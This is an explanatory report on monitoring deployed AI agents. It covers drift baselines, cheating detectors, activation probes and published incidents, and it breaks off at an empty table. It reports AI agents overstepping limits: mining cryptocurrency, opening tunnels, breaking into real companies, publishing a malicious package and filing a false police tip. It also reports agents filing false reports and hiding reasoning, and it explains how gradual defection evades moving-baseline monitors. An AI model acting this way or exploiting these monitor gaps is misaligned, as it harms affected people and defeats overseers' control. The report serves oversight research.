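An overseer can set the limits of normal behavior once, from an early period, or keep recomputing them from recent data. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared these approaches on a simulated group of agents.

Each agent used GPT-4o-mini and had a memory of questions and answers. The agents kept asking one another questions and saving the replies. Eight of the ten questions had fixed answers, while the answers to the other two changed from time to time, as a stock price does. Agents that never replaced a saved answer fell to about 20% accuracy, or chance level, on those two. The agents therefore had to keep learning, and the group's behavior kept changing.

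The monitor compared the agents' answers across time and reduced the state of the whole group to one value per step. It raised an alarm when this value was more than a set number of standard deviations from its average over a reference period. When the monitor used fixed limits computed from steps 100 to 300, the value drifted out of range as the agents learned, setting off repeated alarms. The value stayed mostly in range when the monitor recomputed the limits from the most recent 200 steps.

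Helm and colleagues then made one agent defect by sometimes giving a planted phrase instead of an answer. When the defection was sudden, it set off several alarms in a row under the moving limits. When it grew gradually to the same peak, the limits moved with it and the number stayed mostly in range. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden defection but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

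To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 100 replications each with no defection, a fast defection and a slow defection, using a simple program that behaved similarly in place of the language model. They tried limits of two, three and five standard deviations and plotted the exceedance rate, the share of replications in which the alarm went off at each step. The fast defection produced sharp spikes at all three limits. The slow defection produced lower rates throughout, and at five standard deviations its curve was almost the same as with no defection. On steady, normally distributed data, about 5%, 0.3% and 0.0001% of steps would exceed the three limits by chance. The five-standard-deviation limit therefore gave the fewest false alarms, but the slow defection was also hardest to detect at that limit.

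In a larger simulation with 100,000 agents, 100 agents defected gradually, and 57% of the others ended up with the planted phrase in memory. The alarm went off 35% less often than in matched networks without defectors. With a smaller set of questions, a single defector reached all the other agents, but in networks of 1,000 or more agents the alarm went off 40% to 80% more often. An overseer would struggle to notice such a rise without a network free of defectors for comparison.

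### Why moving limits forget

Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, permanent shift, moving limits detect it better than chance only for the length of the reference period, which is 200 steps here. After that, the reference data all postdate the shift, so the new behavior counts as normal.

If the baseline keeps updating, the alarm may detect a change only briefly. Suppose the monitored number jumps by four standard deviations, and the alarm goes off at three. The shifted values raise both the average and the spread of the reference data, so after nine steps an average new value no longer sets off the alarm. The overseer should therefore investigate the first alarm instead of waiting to see whether it persists.

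A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test does not solve this problem. If its baseline moves, its scores return to normal once the reference period contains only data from after the shift. If its baseline is fixed, it adds up harmless changes along with deviant ones.

The main theorem is that, given enough defectors, some gradual defection can move the group by a chosen amount, up to a cap, while keeping the chance of an alarm at every step as close as desired to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that normal values are independent and keep the same distribution, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge is untrue even in their simulation. They also prove that fixed limits almost always flag a large harmless shift. They state that fixed limits detect adversarial change, but the proof does not cover that claim.

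Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate harmless learning and catch every adversary. The theorem supports this for monitors with moving limits. The limit on detecting reward hacks supports it more generally, since no monitor can distinguish harmless learning from a defection that leaves the same record.

A counterexample to the conjecture would be a monitor that catches every gradual defection without raising more false alarms when agents learn something true. In the simulation, learning should not make agents wrong about the eight questions with fixed answers, but the planted phrase does. A monitor that had those answers could detect the damage and ignore changes in the agents' answers to the other two questions. If the defector lied only about those two, the monitor would need their current answers too. The conjecture therefore seems plausible for monitors that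 observe only behavior, but doubtful for monitors that can check behavior against facts. Helm and colleagues do not specify its exact conditions, so nobody can strictly prove or refute it yet.

### Alarm rules tuned on another model

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether an overseer who replaces the agent's model can at least keep the old alarm rules. In each 100-turn dialogue, a model had to track changing quantities, such as a budget or warehouse stock. For each model, the questions changed in difficulty partway through 18 dialogues and stayed equally difficult throughout the other 12. The model received a correct summary of the current state at every turn, so earlier mistakes could not build up.

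Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of the 18 drifting dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A threshold rule on coherence, which measures whether successive steps of the model's reasoning contradict each other, detected more of them but also flagged stable dialogues. For Llama, it flagged 11 of the 18 drifting dialogues (61%) and 6 of the 12 stable ones (50%), which is barely informative. It worked much better on Gemma, where it flagged 16 of the 18 drifting dialogues (89%) and 3 of the 12 stable ones (25%), but an overseer would not have known that in advance.

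The CUSUM did poorly partly because its design prevented alarms before turn 40, even though the difficulty sometimes changed at turn 34. Şenol later tried a version that compares each dialogue with its own first 30 turns. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of 18 drifting dialogues for that model, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. It raised no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stable dialogues but three in Llama's. This version also needs the correct answers, which an overseer rarely has.

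A detector that uses the start of each run as its baseline can also miss an early decline in accuracy. When the models worked from the full conversation instead of the summary, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. Most of that decline happened before the detector had a reference period to compare it with.

### Re-fitting at each version change

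*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for new model versions. The overseer suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, and builds and validates a new one before letting the agent resume. This prevents the false alarms that would result from comparing the new model's behavior with the old model's.

The drawback of re-fitting the baseline to a new version is that the new version then defines what is normal. If the new version has weakened tests to hide bugs since its first day, the new baseline will include that behavior. The overseer should compare the two versions before discarding the old baseline. Re-fitting also requires a lot of data. An overseer who changes models every few months may never collect the about 300,000 normal runs needed to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. And if the provider updates the model without announcing it, the overseer will not know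 to start the procedure.

### Keeping a frozen baseline beside a moving one

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

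*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) illustrates the opposite risk. A simulated agent gradually moved from mostly safe tools to riskier ones that its rules still allowed. The score from a detector that compared the agent with its own recent history reached 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the new behavior entered that history. A score based on a frozen record of the first 50 steps kept rising, but it crossed its threshold only 206 steps after the drift began. Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate, and a new kind of task could cause the same shift in tool use.

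Using both baselines helps the overseer tell these cases apart. If both raise an alarm, the change is probably recent and fast. If only the frozen one does, the change was gradual, or happened so long ago that the moving one has adjusted to it. Neither pattern shows whether the change is harmful, so someone has to find the cause. If the change is harmless, the overseer can freeze a new baseline, which stops the repeated alarms.

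The overseer could also choose between a moving and a frozen baseline for each measure. A moving baseline suits measures that harmless changes often affect, such as run length and tool shares, while a frozen one suits behavior that should stay rare whatever the model or task, such as sending company data to an unknown address.

### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

If the overseer gives each version of the agent the same test tasks, a new mix of tasks cannot explain a change in behavior. Running the tasks with and without the agent's memory, as Huang and colleagues did, also separates the effect of the memory from the effect of the model. Ten test runs of 50 actions each would give the 500 actions needed for the credential count. But the tasks have to give the agent a chance to read credentials, and an agent that recognizes the tests may behave better than usual.

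*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to referring the request to a person. If the type changes for 40 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 4%, and the overseer knows which 40 to inspect. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

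A drift of 4% may also be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. The overseer should therefore run the old version twice before testing the new one.

Inspecting every changed result takes time, but there may be no reliable shortcut. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals that might show which tasks a new version handles worse. One signal was based on how the probability of the model's output changed between versions. On coding problems, its AUROC was 80% for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but 59% for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

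Regular replays can also reveal silent updates, especially if the overseer pools the results. In Şenol's simulations, a single 100-turn dialogue reliably revealed a drop in accuracy only if the drop was at least about 50 percentage points. Pooling six dialogues lowered this threshold to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10.

### Human approval of baseline updates

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block a model update if it fails safety or performance standards, and a review before anyone adopts the update. The overseer can treat baseline updates the same way. In *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for deployed agents, users mark alerts as true or false, and the software uses these labels to propose new reference examples. It tests both the old and new sets before switching.

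This makes a bad update less likely to go unnoticed, but the labels come mainly from alerts, so reviewers may never see a gradual change that doesn't raise one. *Nautilus Compass* partly addresses this by also asking users about borderline cases.

Reviewers may also approve too much, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands. A series of small updates makes this worse because each one looks harmless. For example, a reviewer could easily approve each small weekly rise in credential reads and miss that reads have tripled since the spring, which needs an explanation. The reviewer should therefore see the total change since the last thorough review as well as the change since the last update.

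## Adding labelled faults, written reasoning and internal activity

A baseline of normal behavior can only show that a run is unusual, however well the overseer maintains it. The overseer may also have examples of known faults, the text the agent wrote while working, or access to the activity inside the agent's model. Each can reveal deviations that the baseline misses, but each also misses some kinds of deviation.

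### Training on labelled faults

With examples of faulty runs, the overseer can model faulty behavior as well as normal behavior, and score each run by which model predicts it better. The overseer then no longer has to guess what deviant behavior looks like to compute a likelihood ratio. The examples also help it catch faults made up of ordinary actions. For example, when an agent keeps reopening the same file, no single step is unusual, but a detector trained on many such loops can learn to recognize them.

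*TrajAD* had no large collection of labelled faults to use, so it created one from successful trajectories on 13 tasks, ranging from mathematics and programming to web browsing. It inserted an error at a chosen step in each trajectory and had a language model continue the run consistently with the error, so the start of each fault was known exactly. This produced 31,742 faulty trajectories, which were paired with the originals for a total of 63,484.

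The faults are of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. In some runs the agent reasons badly or calls the wrong tool, and fails. In others it completes the task but repeats steps or takes unnecessary ones. In the rest it continues even though the task is impossible or already finished. When people checked 500 trajectories, they agreed with the labelled kind of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its labelled location in 94.5%.

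The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to judge whether a trajectory is faulty and to name the first faulty step. They compared it with models without this training. They counted a location as correct only if the model also gave a roughly correct description of the error, because models could otherwise score about 70% by guessing step numbers.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1, averaged over normal and faulty runs | Faults correctly located |
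|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 83% | 82% | 0.82 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 79% | 69% | 0.70 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76% | 70% | 0.68 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 69% | 65% | 0.64 | 9% |
| Phi-3 Mini, untrained | 68% | 28% | 0.31 | 3% |

The largest gain is in locating the fault, which would let the software return the agent to the step before the fault instead of restarting the task. Detection is still too imprecise for rare faults. Half of the test trajectories are normal, so the figures imply that TrajAD flags about 17% of normal ones. If one run in 1,000 were faulty, only about 0.5% of TrajAD's alarms would be correct. Using a larger model did not help: a trained Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.79.

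### Faults unlike the labelled ones

Most of the labelled faults in TrajAD are mistakes rather than misconduct. If the coding agent fixes the bug efficiently but steals a deployment key along the way, the theft does not clearly fit any of the three kinds of fault. The detector might flag the theft as a detour if it adds unnecessary steps, but probably not if the agent hides it in steps that the task requires.

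The researchers did test TrajAD on an unfamiliar domain, by training a version without any tasks in simulated physical environments and then testing it on those tasks. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for a version trained on them, though it located only 38% of faults instead of 53%. But the new domain contained the same three kinds of fault. A language model had also written the rest of each faulty run after the inserted error, while the normal runs were originals, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that model's writing.

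A detector built from labelled faults can miss a new kind of fault, just as a CUSUM can miss a deviation that it models wrongly. If the detector scores actions by their log-likelihood ratio, the average score is positive only if the new deviation resembles the labelled faults more than it resembles normal behavior. Suppose an agent repeats an earlier action in 10% of its steps in normal runs and 50% in the labelled faulty runs, while an agent that steals efficiently does so in only 5%. If the score depends only on repetition, a normal run averages −0.37 nats per action and the stealing agent −0.48, so the stealing agent appears safer than a normal one. A two-sided test against the baseline could at least detect that 5% is unusually low.

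An overseer could measure this weakness by training on two kinds of fault and testing on the third, which the TrajAD experiments did not do. In King and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar attacks, four of five detectors did little better than chance, so adding a fault-trained detector to the baseline seems safer than replacing the baseline.

### Judging purpose from the written record

A language model that reads the trajectory does not need labelled faults, because it can compare the agent's actions with its instructions. For example, it can distinguish an agent that needed a password for a deployment the user requested from one that opened the same password file when the task was to correct a spelling mistake. A count of credential reads would treat both alike. The agent's written reasoning can also reveal a plan, and it is most useful when the misbehavior leaves little trace in the actions,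 such as when an agent deliberately does poor work.

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether a monitor can foresee misconduct when it sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The benchmark's 1,000 trajectories have 5 to 10 steps each and cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote them in pairs, one honest and one driven by a hidden objective. In one example, someone running PhD admissions publishes the criteria, changes the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit with faculty members. Each step is normal, but together they can make it easier to admit candidates chosen in advance.

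A baseline of action frequencies would be of little use here, because each step is meant to look harmless by itself. The researchers also removed wording such as "presented as" that could reveal the objective. Human annotators still averaged an F1 of 0.91, excluding a few who scored below 0.3. Two small models scored only 0.67, which a monitor would get by always predicting misconduct.

The table shows three of the stronger results and how reasoning affected one of those models. For the last column, the researchers assume that 8% of trajectories are unethical. This is roughly the share of user requests to language models that are malicious, which they use because the rate of misbehavior by agents is unknown.

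| Monitor | F1 | Unethical trajectories missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.80 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.59 | 52% | 88% |

Gemma had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but most of its alarms at the 8% rate would be false. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on about 500 honest trajectories, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 were deviant, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

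The Qwen3 monitors missed more when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind these misses and most often found that the monitors had trusted formal procedures too readily or had judged each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Qwen3-8B did become more precise, with precision at the 8% rate rising from under 45% to 83%. Reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-30B's misses without improving its precision.

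The Qwen3Guard models, trained to catch openly harmful content, did far worse, with F1 scores from 0.18 to 0.26. Again, training on known harms did not carry over to a different kind of harm.

Foresight is also limited in a way that better monitors cannot fix, because an honest admissions officer could take the same steps for good reasons. Human annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An early alarm is a reason to watch the agent's next steps closely, but it is only weak evidence that the agent is deviant.

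### Telling cheating from honest failure

When an agent's score is higher than its real progress, it may have cheated or made mistakes. A monitor that treats every gap as cheating will flag many honest mistakes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) introduces a task to test whether monitors can tell the two apart.

The agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of listed orders marked complete. It can cheat by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Suppose there are six orders. An honest agent that processes all six but gets three wrong scores 100%, though its real progress is 50%. An agent that processes three correctly and removes the other three has the same figures. Kezendirane separates them by replaying each run, undoing the suspected trick and recalculating the score. Restoring the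 removed orders cuts the cheating agent's score to 50%, while the honest agent's stays at 100%.

The main test used 60 runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 with attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The monitors saw the full log with a list of what each action had changed. Kezendirane told them either to count only the two known tricks as cheating (strict instructions) or to count anything that raised the score without real progress (broad instructions).

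| Monitor | Cheating runs caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict instructions | 13 | 20 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad instructions | 4 | 0 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, strict instructions | 6 | 1 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad instructions | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 98% |

The AUROC compares cheating runs only with honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. For Llama, changing the instructions mostly exchanged missed cheating for false alarms. Gemini was much better at the task itself and separated the two groups better. Its AUROC was 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 66% to 93% because there were so few cheating runs. The fixed rules beat both models because the rules describe exactly the two tricks that Kezendirane built into the task.

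Kezendirane then tried a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders can add two orders from outside the task, complete them, and raise its score from 50% to 67%. Neither the fixed rules nor Gemini, under either set of instructions, flagged any of the 25 scripted runs that used this trick. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but did not classify it as cheating.

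With strict instructions and the plain log, Llama flagged all 25 runs that used the trick and none of the 25 honest failures. But all its explanations wrongly claimed that the agent had removed orders from the list. Llama seems to have reacted to any change in the list without understanding it. If normal runs rarely add orders, a simple baseline that counts such changes would probably have caught the trick too. A reviewer who checked Llama's explanations against the log might have dismissed all 25 true alarms.

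Llama's false alarms were also hard to explain. In another test, with strict instructions and the list of changes, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had scores below their real progress, so inflated scores cannot have set off the alarms.

Kezendirane points out that even the labels in this study describe behavior rather than intent, since an agent may remove an order out of confusion. A reader can only infer an agent's purpose from its instructions, actions and stated reasons.

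### When agents write down less of their reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes down the parts that matter. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that more of this reasoning will take place inside the model (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

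An overseer with access to the model can instead look at its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

### Fitting the baseline to activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the baseline method to activations. The overseer records the model's activations on trusted inputs, fits a distribution to those activations, and flags later inputs that produce very different ones. The hope is to catch a model that reaches a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way, even if the overseer doesn't know in advance what that way is.

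A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If x is the list of activations for a new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted inputs, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The distance depends on how much each activation normally varies. Suppose two independent activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 on trusted inputs. A difference of 1 from the mean adds 0.25 to d² for the first and 100 for the second. If trusted activations follow a normal distribution, ranking inputs by d² is the same as ranking them by surprisal.

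Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on models with a built-in fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the question contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers. The detectors then had to pick out the questions that triggered the faulty rule from a set of hard questions with new names.

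| Task | Mistral, average AUROC | Mistral, best | Llama, average AUROC | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

The averages are taken across detectors, and the best figures are for the most successful detector, which an overseer could not have identified without labelled faults. No detector worked on all models and tasks. Results on arithmetic were excellent, but on city populations the same methods worked for Mistral and failed for Llama. The population task was unusually hard because, by accident, the correct answer was always "true" on the easy questions and never on the hard ones. Detection was still poor on the sentiment task, which had no such extreme shift.

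When the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, the Mahalanobis detector still had an average AUROC of 83% for Mistral and 75% for Llama. A baseline fitted to outputs cannot detect the fault in these cases. Part of the detector's performance may come from the names rather than the reasoning. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the tests with only one name of each kind, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors had been responding to the names.

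Combining several detectors may not help much. Tasks that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others, and the AUROCs of two common ways of scoring activations had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors that measured how activations affected the answer were more independent, but simply combining them with the others did not improve the results.

### Forecasting unauthorized actions

A detector can do better if the overseer uses labelled faults to decide which activations matter. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) did this for agents that exceed their permissions. Its benchmark contains tasks such as exporting data or granting access, each in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy line allows or forbids the export. A baseline of tool calls gives the export the same surprisal in both versions, so it cannot distinguish the violation from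 the permitted export.

The researchers trained a probe that takes a weighted sum of activations after the agent has reasoned but before it writes the tool call. The training examples included violations, other actions, and the same actions in the version that permits them. The last group forces the probe to look for whether an action has permission instead of what kind of action it is. The researchers then compared the probe on fresh tasks with a classifier trained on the text and with a language model that read the agent's history and reasoning. All figures in the table are AUROCs:

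| What the monitor forecasts, and when | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, after the agent reads the deciding fact | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Violation, just before the action | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| False final report, just before the report | 72% | 79% | 66% |
| Same, with the agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 81% | 78% | 65% |

Just before the action, the probe was no more accurate than reading the text. When the agent had been told to hide its reasoning, the probe had a clear advantage over the language model but not over the text classifier. Its main advantage is that it needs very little computing, about a hundred-millionth of what the agent's own turn requires, so an overseer could run it before every action. The language model uses 4 to 64 times as much computing as the agent.

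The alarm threshold allowed about 10% false alarms on permitted versions of the critical actions. On new tasks, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of those permitted actions, depending on the model. Many false alarms would remain if violations were rare, but they are tolerable if the response is mild. At the first alarm in a run, the software adjusted the agent's activations and had the agent redo the step. At later alarms, the software asked a simulated approver. For one model, Gemma 4, these responses cut the share of test runs with a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent completed as many permitted tasks as before.

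A single check was much less effective. When the software intervened only once, 70% of the violations it had prevented in Gemma 4 still happened within the next six turns. An overseer who measured only the flagged step would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

The probe responds to whether the agent treats an action as authorized, and the agent can be wrong. It worked fairly well on kinds of violation absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 81%. But it missed attacks whose hidden instructions were written as if they came from the user, because the agent took those instructions as genuine. After the researchers recalibrated the probe on 29 tasks from a benchmark of such attacks, the attack success rate on other tasks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma 4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for another model.

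Fayyazi and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be detected without access to activations. Some agents took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. After such a request, 70% of final reports were false, compared with 8% after other violations. Part of the gap comes from one model that often made these requests and also often filed false reports, but the odds of a false report were still seven times as high after accounting for the model and task. A simple rule about the order of events in the log could catch these requests.

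The researchers did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe, and they cite evidence that such training can defeat this kind of monitor. Probes also don't always outperform readers on subtler problems. On *PreAct-Bench*, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 of 0.77, lower than the scores of GPT-5.4 and the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

### Translating activations into text

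A probe detects only what its training labels define. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description must contain information about the activation. A person or another model can then read it for signs of trouble that nobody had labelled.

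When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. Such cases matter to an overseer who replays fixed tasks. The tool's training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

At least one company already uses internal activity to monitor agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a review by a language model. Lindsey, at Anthropic, writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

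## What monitoring of deployed agents has caught and missed

Most published cases of deviant agents come from AI companies' own training runs, tests and internal use, where developers keep full records. The monitors in these cases were mainly firewalls, automated searches and language models that read transcripts, rather than baselines of normal behavior. But the accounts usually contain enough detail to judge whether a coarse baseline would have caught the same behavior.

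### Firewall alarms at Alibaba

Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to do programming and similar tasks. ROME's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself, although no task called for them. It had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. It had also opened a tunnel to an outside address, which can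 let an outside computer past a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

A coarse baseline would probably have been enough to catch this behavior. An agent doing programming tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, has little reason to probe a company's network or contact mining services, so a count of such connections should have risen far above normal. Processor use would have been a worse measure because the processors on a training server are busy anyway. The firewall needed no model of the agent because it enforced security policies on network traffic.

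In *Let It Flow*, which log the team checked mattered more than which detector it used. The first sign of trouble came from the firewall, not from the training curves, which track how well the agent is learning. But the firewall alerts pointed only to the servers, so the team needed the agent's own records to find the cause. The paper does not report how long the activity had gone on before the first alert, or how long the team took to trace it to the agent.

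### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test required the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

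Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a detector plenty of evidence. Detection took so long because no one searched the records sooner. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to CyberScoop, that review had begun only the week before the company disclosed them, and two of the three affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions themselves. The search also missed a set of transcripts of runs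 with internet access, so the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August.

A baseline that counted kinds of action would have helped little, because looking for weaknesses and stealing passwords are normal in such a test. Comparing runs with one another could also have failed, since four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

A baseline that recorded where the agent's connections went would have done much better. In an isolated environment, no connection to a public address should succeed, so even one success is strong evidence that something is wrong. The overseer has to take this expectation from the environment's design, because a baseline fitted to past runs in the misconfigured environment might have counted such connections as normal.

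Internet access is much weaker evidence of misconduct outside isolated environments. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts contained misconduct that severe. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years to finish.

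It is hard to know what the scan missed. It found all four incidents, but they were not a random sample of such incidents, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. Even with a random sample, finding four out of four would show with 95% confidence only that the scan catches at least 47% of such incidents. The first stage would also have missed misconduct that involved no internet access, such as weakening a test to hide a bug.

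### Reasoning that misled the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A group of monitors that read the agents' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the other two.

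The monitor concluded that no real harm was taking place because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was working in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the trajectory with clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that were given the tool results one at a time, without the rest of the trajectory, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

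An overseer could therefore show one monitor the tool results without the agent's reasoning. The agent's explanations also don't affect a coarse baseline, such as a count of its actions. For example, a test run that is supposed to be offline should never publish a package on PyPI, whatever the agent writes about it.

The Opus 4.7 incident is evidence for monitoring an agent's reasoning. The model wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the test allowed the attack. A summary of its actions would have left out that it knew the company was real. An overseer who monitored only reasoning or only actions would have had trouble with one of these incidents.

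These results probably make the live monitors look better than they are, since Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not flag an agent that misuses its authorized access.

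### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe behavior of this kind. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description.

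Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to homicide investigators, so it did little harm. But nobody in the department knew it came from an AI system until Anthropic told them.

The order in which Anthropic searched its records probably explains much of the delay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In those runs, Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins and turned to milder ones only after finding none, which was a sensible order but left the milder incidents undiscovered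 for longer.

The tip also looked much like ordinary work. Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A baseline that recorded only clicks, typing and form submissions could not have distinguished the tip from a harmless request for a brochure, because the tip was harmful due to who received it and because it was false.

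An overseer could put forms on police and court websites in their own category. Agents would rarely submit these forms in normal runs, so the baseline could flag a submission. But someone would have to think of this category beforehand, along with one for every other kind of sensitive recipient.

The evidence also consists of a single action, so the overseer cannot wait for more to accumulate. A CUSUM that starts from zero with a threshold of ln 1000 raises an alarm after one event only if the event is at least 1,000 times as common in the overseer's model of deviance as in the baseline. If normal agents submit a form to the police in one action out of a million, the overseer would have to assume that deviant agents do so in at least one out of a thousand. Even then, an alarm after the submission would come too late to stop it, so the software would have to check the form before the agent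 submits it.

The false tip belongs to one of four categories of behavior in Anthropic's report. The company withheld many details to protect the affected organizations, so the last two columns below are rough judgments:

| What Claude did | What a coarse log might contain | Would a count reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
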